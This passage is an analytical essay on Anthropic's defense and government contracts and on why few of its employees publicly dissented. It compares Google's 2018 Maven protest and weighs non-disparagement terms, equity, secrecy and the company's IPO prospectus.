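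Palantir's demand is reasonable for a company that handles other organizations' secrets, but meeting it would take away one of Anthropic's main ways of spotting misuse. Anthropic had already accepted that it would see nothing on the Pentagon's classified networks. If it agreed to the demand, it would accept much the same lack of visibility for commercial customers, this time with a model so powerful that Anthropic had thought new monitoring necessary.

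### Government work outside the Pentagon

Anthropic's other government business grew during the dispute. On October 27, eight months after Trump's order, it announced a new agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) that gives federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments a 40 percent discount. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reported that about 500 public bodies were using Claude. It also reported that use by federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, and that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown eightfold since February.

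These figures come from Anthropic, which gave no starting numbers, so the growth may have been from a low base. Anthropic also estimates that the discount will save the government $1 billion. If so, agencies would pay about $1.5 billion for services with a list price of $2.5 billion, over a period the company did not specify. Those payments would be more than seven times the maximum value of the 2025 Pentagon agreement. No agency has to spend anything, but Anthropic evidently expects civilian government to become a much bigger customer than the Pentagon ever was.

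Most of the work it describes is ordinary, such as clearing backlogs, processing forms and rewriting old software. Anthropic still advertises that some of its models are approved for Pentagon data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, even though the Pentagon has banned its products.

The exception to this ordinary work is Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were eager to have it by June, but the White House had not told them whether they could. In October Anthropic described how a federal security team had used Mythos to find and fix a flaw that human testers had missed a month earlier and that could have let an attacker take over an important system.

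Defensive work of this kind should be easier for safety-minded employees to support than air strikes, though attackers can also use a model that finds flaws. In August, while government lawyers were arguing in the California case that Anthropic could not be trusted, the court noted that the government was discussing the use of Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". The court did not list those contexts.

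## Why so little dissent was visible

In the two years after the Palantir deal was announced, Claude went from summarizing documents to helping plan air strikes. Anthropic's employees have published no petition against the deal, and no one who left is known to have publicly given it as a reason. The press has reported unease among some employees, but none of them has come forward by name.

The closest thing to an exception is the February 2026 departure of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* reported the news alongside its own list of the company's compromises, which included its work with the Pentagon and Palantir. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organization, but the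 passage The Decoder quotes does not mention Palantir. His remark could reflect concern about military customers or fatigue from commercial deadlines.

An organized protest would probably have become public. People with access to Amodei's internal messages leaked them to journalists in 2025 and again in 2026, and a petition with dozens of names would have been at least as newsworthy. A single resignation is much easier to miss, since people often leave technology companies without explaining why.

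### Google's protest in 2018

In 2018, Google's employees dissented visibly over military AI. The company had agreed to help Project Maven identify people and vehicles in drone footage, under a contract worth about $9 million. It had not announced the work, and many employees learned of it from colleagues or the press. About 4,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse the following year and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote the criticism of military AI that appeared a month before the Palantir deal, helped organize the protest.

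Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than 5 percent signed the letter and roughly one in 7,000 resigned. Anthropic had between 200 and 2,300 employees when it signed with Palantir. At Google's rates, between 10 and 110 of them would have signed a letter and less than one would have resigned. The lack of a resignation in November 2024 therefore needs no explanation. The lack of even a short petition is more surprising, given how many of the staff had joined because they worried about AI.

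The industry had also changed by then. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies the same month as the Palantir deal, apparently without public protest from its staff. At least one OpenAI employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, left over the company's 2026 deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026).

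Technology workers were still protesting, however. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported on an open letter that groups of workers at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft published on February 27, 2026. The workers connected Anthropic's refusal to their own campaigns for disclosure of what their employers sold to agencies involved in deportations. Amazon's cloud business was one of the three partners in the Palantir deal, and organizing was more visible at Amazon than at Anthropic, although it concerned other contracts.

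### Agreement, and objectors who never joined

Most of Anthropic's staff may have seen nothing to protest. The company had recruited people who feared that humans would lose control of AI, and helping analysts read secret reports does not obviously make that more likely. Evan Hubinger said much the same in public, and a frequent critic of Anthropic largely agreed with him.

The agreement was not unanimous. The employees who asked Amodei in 2024 whether Claude might help to kill people were plainly worried about military use itself. The agreement should also have weakened over time, because by January 2026 Amodei was warning that democracies could turn AI against their own citizens. That gave even employees who cared only about catastrophe a reason to look harder at the company's work for the Pentagon. But by then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over this danger, which may have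 satisfied the people who shared his concern.

People who strongly object to military work may also have avoided Anthropic. This probably affected hiring after November 7, 2024, when applicants could read about the deal. But it cannot explain why so little dissent was visible that month, because most employees had joined before Anthropic said anything publicly about intelligence work.

People who believe that no one should build the most powerful AI systems would mostly not have applied to Anthropic. Those who joined had mostly accepted its founding belief about careful developers, which makes it easier to accept the Pentagon as a customer. Google, by contrast, had hired its engineers to work on products such as search and email, and had no reason to select for that belief.

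### Early notice and the restrictions

Google's employees were angry partly because they had discovered Maven for themselves. Anthropic's leaders avoided leaving staff to find out that way, if Hubinger was right that they had been very open with them. But advance notice helps only if it includes what people need to know. Amodei compared the work to speeding up paperwork, and another employee still felt the need to check which rules applied to it.

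Openness should have prevented surprises like the February 2026 reports about the Caracas raid. Axios reported unease among engineers the same month. Early notice may have kept people calm until events went beyond what they had expected, but a single unnamed source is not enough to establish that.

The published restrictions probably reassured some people more than the notice did. The employee who checked the terms answered critics by quoting the bans on weapons and disinformation. If those bans made the deal acceptable, one would expect employees to have objected when Anthropic loosened its terms to allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. No such objection is known, but many employees may have been unaware of the changes, which Anthropic never listed publicly.

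OpenAI, which gave the Pentagon more freedom, had more visible dissent in 2026 than Anthropic did. This makes it more plausible that the two restrictions kept Anthropic's staff quiet that year. But OpenAI was larger and had a longer history of public disputes with its safety researchers, so it might have had more dissent anyway.

### Objections inside the company

Some objections stayed inside Anthropic, including the questions Amodei answered at the company-wide meeting in 2024. Employees who can get an answer from the chief executive have less reason to write an open letter.

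Anthropic also had a formal way to report concerns, which an employee described in a LessWrong post in the summer of 2024. Employees would normally raise a worry in Slack. Anyone who wanted to remain anonymous could use an outside reporting platform, which they could reach from a personal computer and after leaving the company. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. An employee who did not trust him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled such reports. A commenter pointed out that this would be awkward for someone with a complaint about her brother. The employee who wrote the post agreed and offered to suggest adding another board member as an option.

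That system covered breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, not objections to a customer. An employee who thought the Palantir deal was wrong could talk to a manager, post in Slack or ask a question at a meeting. Management could then hear the objection, but the employee gained no power over the decision, and outsiders could not tell how many people agreed.

Internal debate therefore explains why some of the criticism wasn't public, but it doesn't explain as well why people kept it internal after the Caracas raid.

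### Non-disparagement terms and equity

Former employees of an AI company may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize it. OpenAI's strict version became public in May 2024. According to an account quoted by Willison (2024), departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, shares they had already earned that were often worth millions of dollars.

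Anthropic then faced questions about its own agreements. McCandlish admitted on LessWrong that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing the terms since June 1, and that it had never tied them to vested equity. People who had signed could now disclose that they had, and the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

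McCandlish's account was not entirely candid. He said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this, and another participant replied that their own agreement had explicitly forbidden them to mention it. In an exchange collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, Habryka asked for a direct answer, and McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential agreement. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic changed course only after OpenAI came under public criticism. Anthropic began removing its terms about two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, which fits that charge.

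Even so, these agreements explain very little of the silence about Palantir. Anthropic had begun removing the terms five months before it announced the deal. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, so an employee who resigned in protest might never have received such an agreement. The terms could have mattered to a few people who had left earlier. One participant asked whether Anthropic would still enforce old agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. McCandlish's published replies did not settle the question, so a former employee who considered the deal immoral but not unsafe might have decided to say nothing.

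Current employees may have felt a milder kind of discouragement if, like Hubinger, they showed the company their posts first.

Money is a more serious possibility, since Anthropic's value rose enormously after 2024. Employees would have lost any unvested shares by resigning, but according to McCandlish, criticizing the company would not have cost them their vested shares.

At least one employee resigned even though it meant forgoing his Anthropic shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, told Axios that employees received no shares until they had worked there for six months, and that he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had left after years of work, presumably with their shares already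 vested.

Many of Anthropic's early employees were in that more comfortable position by 2026. They could have left with the shares they had earned, so unvested equity was less of a barrier for them than for Coxon. But their wealth still depended on the company's success, and they may have been reluctant to damage it. Outsiders can't easily measure that reluctance, and employees might not recognize it in themselves.

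### Secrecy about the uses

Google's protesters knew what the Maven software was for because their colleagues were writing it, whereas Anthropic's staff were building a general-purpose model. Albergotti traced the Pentagon dispute partly to this change in military software, which meant that the models behind consumer chatbots could also end up making life-and-death decisions. An engineer who improved Claude's ability to summarize long documents was helping both insurers and military analysts. Until Anthropic built Claude Gov, most employees had no separate military project to refuse.

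Any employees with clearances who learned of classified uses could not lawfully discuss them, and their colleagues could not protest operations they did not know about.

Secrecy explains the lack of complaints about particular uses, but not the lack of public opposition in principle, because every employee could read in November 2024 that the company was supplying defense agencies. Secrecy also mattered less after newspapers linked Claude to the Caracas raid and then to the bombing of Iran. If only ignorance of Claude's uses had been preventing a large protest, those reports should have prompted one. But the government's attack on Anthropic began within about two weeks of the first reports, and people who might otherwise have criticized their employer may have chosen to support it.

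### What employees did protest

Coxon's resignation shows that Anthropic's researchers were willing to criticize the company publicly about an issue other than the partnership. He announced it on September 7, 2026, in a post that Axios reported had more than 115 million views within days. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected every rival to behave worse.

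Two current employees supported parts of his account. Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building AI. He said he was speaking only for himself.

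Their comments make it unlikely that Anthropic's staff were generally afraid to speak. Both men still worked there, and Hubinger's admission about the missing plan was more damaging than most criticism of a software contract would have been. But Anthropic's employees are unusually free to talk about extinction because the company does so itself. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. An employee who says it is more than 10 percent is agreeing with the chief executive, but calling the Palantir deal a mistake would have meant contradicting him.

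Coxon's case is also an imperfect comparison. He joined Anthropic in about May 2026, long after the deal and months after the Caracas raid, when the company was already known for military work. His reported complaints were about the race to build superintelligence, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he did say that "excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Amodei relies on fear of China to defend supplying the Pentagon, so an employee who shared Coxon's doubt could have objected to the defense work on the same grounds. Coxon does not seem to have made that argument publicly.

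A larger protest had taken place in July through "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies eventually signed it, including senior researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan gave no separate figure for Anthropic, so the share of its staff who signed cannot be calculated from her total.

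The letter shows that AI researchers can organize when they care enough, and that some at Anthropic will sign a public appeal. But its signers asked for coordinated action across the industry, which did not require Anthropic to give up any customer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would not pace development on its own and wanted most such measures to apply to everyone (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). To petition against the Palantir deal, staff would have had to ask Anthropic's leaders to reverse a decision they had made and defended.

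Public resignations from Anthropic over any issue had been rare. Nolan observed that the company had largely avoided the dramatic departures that troubled OpenAI. The small number of visible objections to the Palantir deal may therefore reflect a general habit at Anthropic of arguing in private. If so, outsiders can infer less from it about staff views on military work in particular.

### What Anthropic told investors

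A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first describe the risks to its business, including any from its own staff. The list of risks in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is exceptionally long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern existed "within our organization". The internal worry that Nolan quotes is thus about extinction, while the warnings about government that she reports concern the company's reputation and sales. Anthropic expected that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual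 protection.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) had reported a warning about customers three weeks earlier, and noted that companies routinely give such warnings about policy changes. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

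These passages are limited evidence about the staff. Lawyers write risk sections to protect a company from later lawsuits, so they include remote dangers and describe likely ones cautiously. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus, despite its length, played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. A company with that aim would have little reason to say much about employees who objected to a customer on moral grounds.

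The prospectus gave employees some formal power they had lacked in 2024. Employees other than the co-founders were to receive Class E shares, which have no financial value but carry votes on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz calculated that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. But shareholders seldom vote on individual contracts, so the new shares would probably not let employees block a deal like the one with Palantir. They would also need the support of the founders, who favored the defense work.

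### Telling approval from reluctant acceptance

Non-disparagement terms and fear of speaking are the weakest explanations, given what Anthropic changed in 2024 and what its researchers said in 2026. It is much harder to distinguish people who approved of the deal from people who disliked it but considered it less important than preventing an AI catastrophe, because neither group would have signed a petition or resigned. Employees' questions to Amodei in 2024 show that some had doubts, but it is unclear whether his answer persuaded them or they decided the matter was not worth pursuing.

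Private records could settle more of this. Anthropic may have the questions employees submitted before the 2024 meeting, the Slack discussions that followed, or exit interview notes from the next few months. Even an anonymous survey today would help if it compared people hired before and after the announcement. If the longer-serving employees disapproved more often, Anthropic's later hiring probably filtered out many objectors. If the two groups gave similar answers, the staff more likely accepted the work from the beginning, though some early objectors might already have left.
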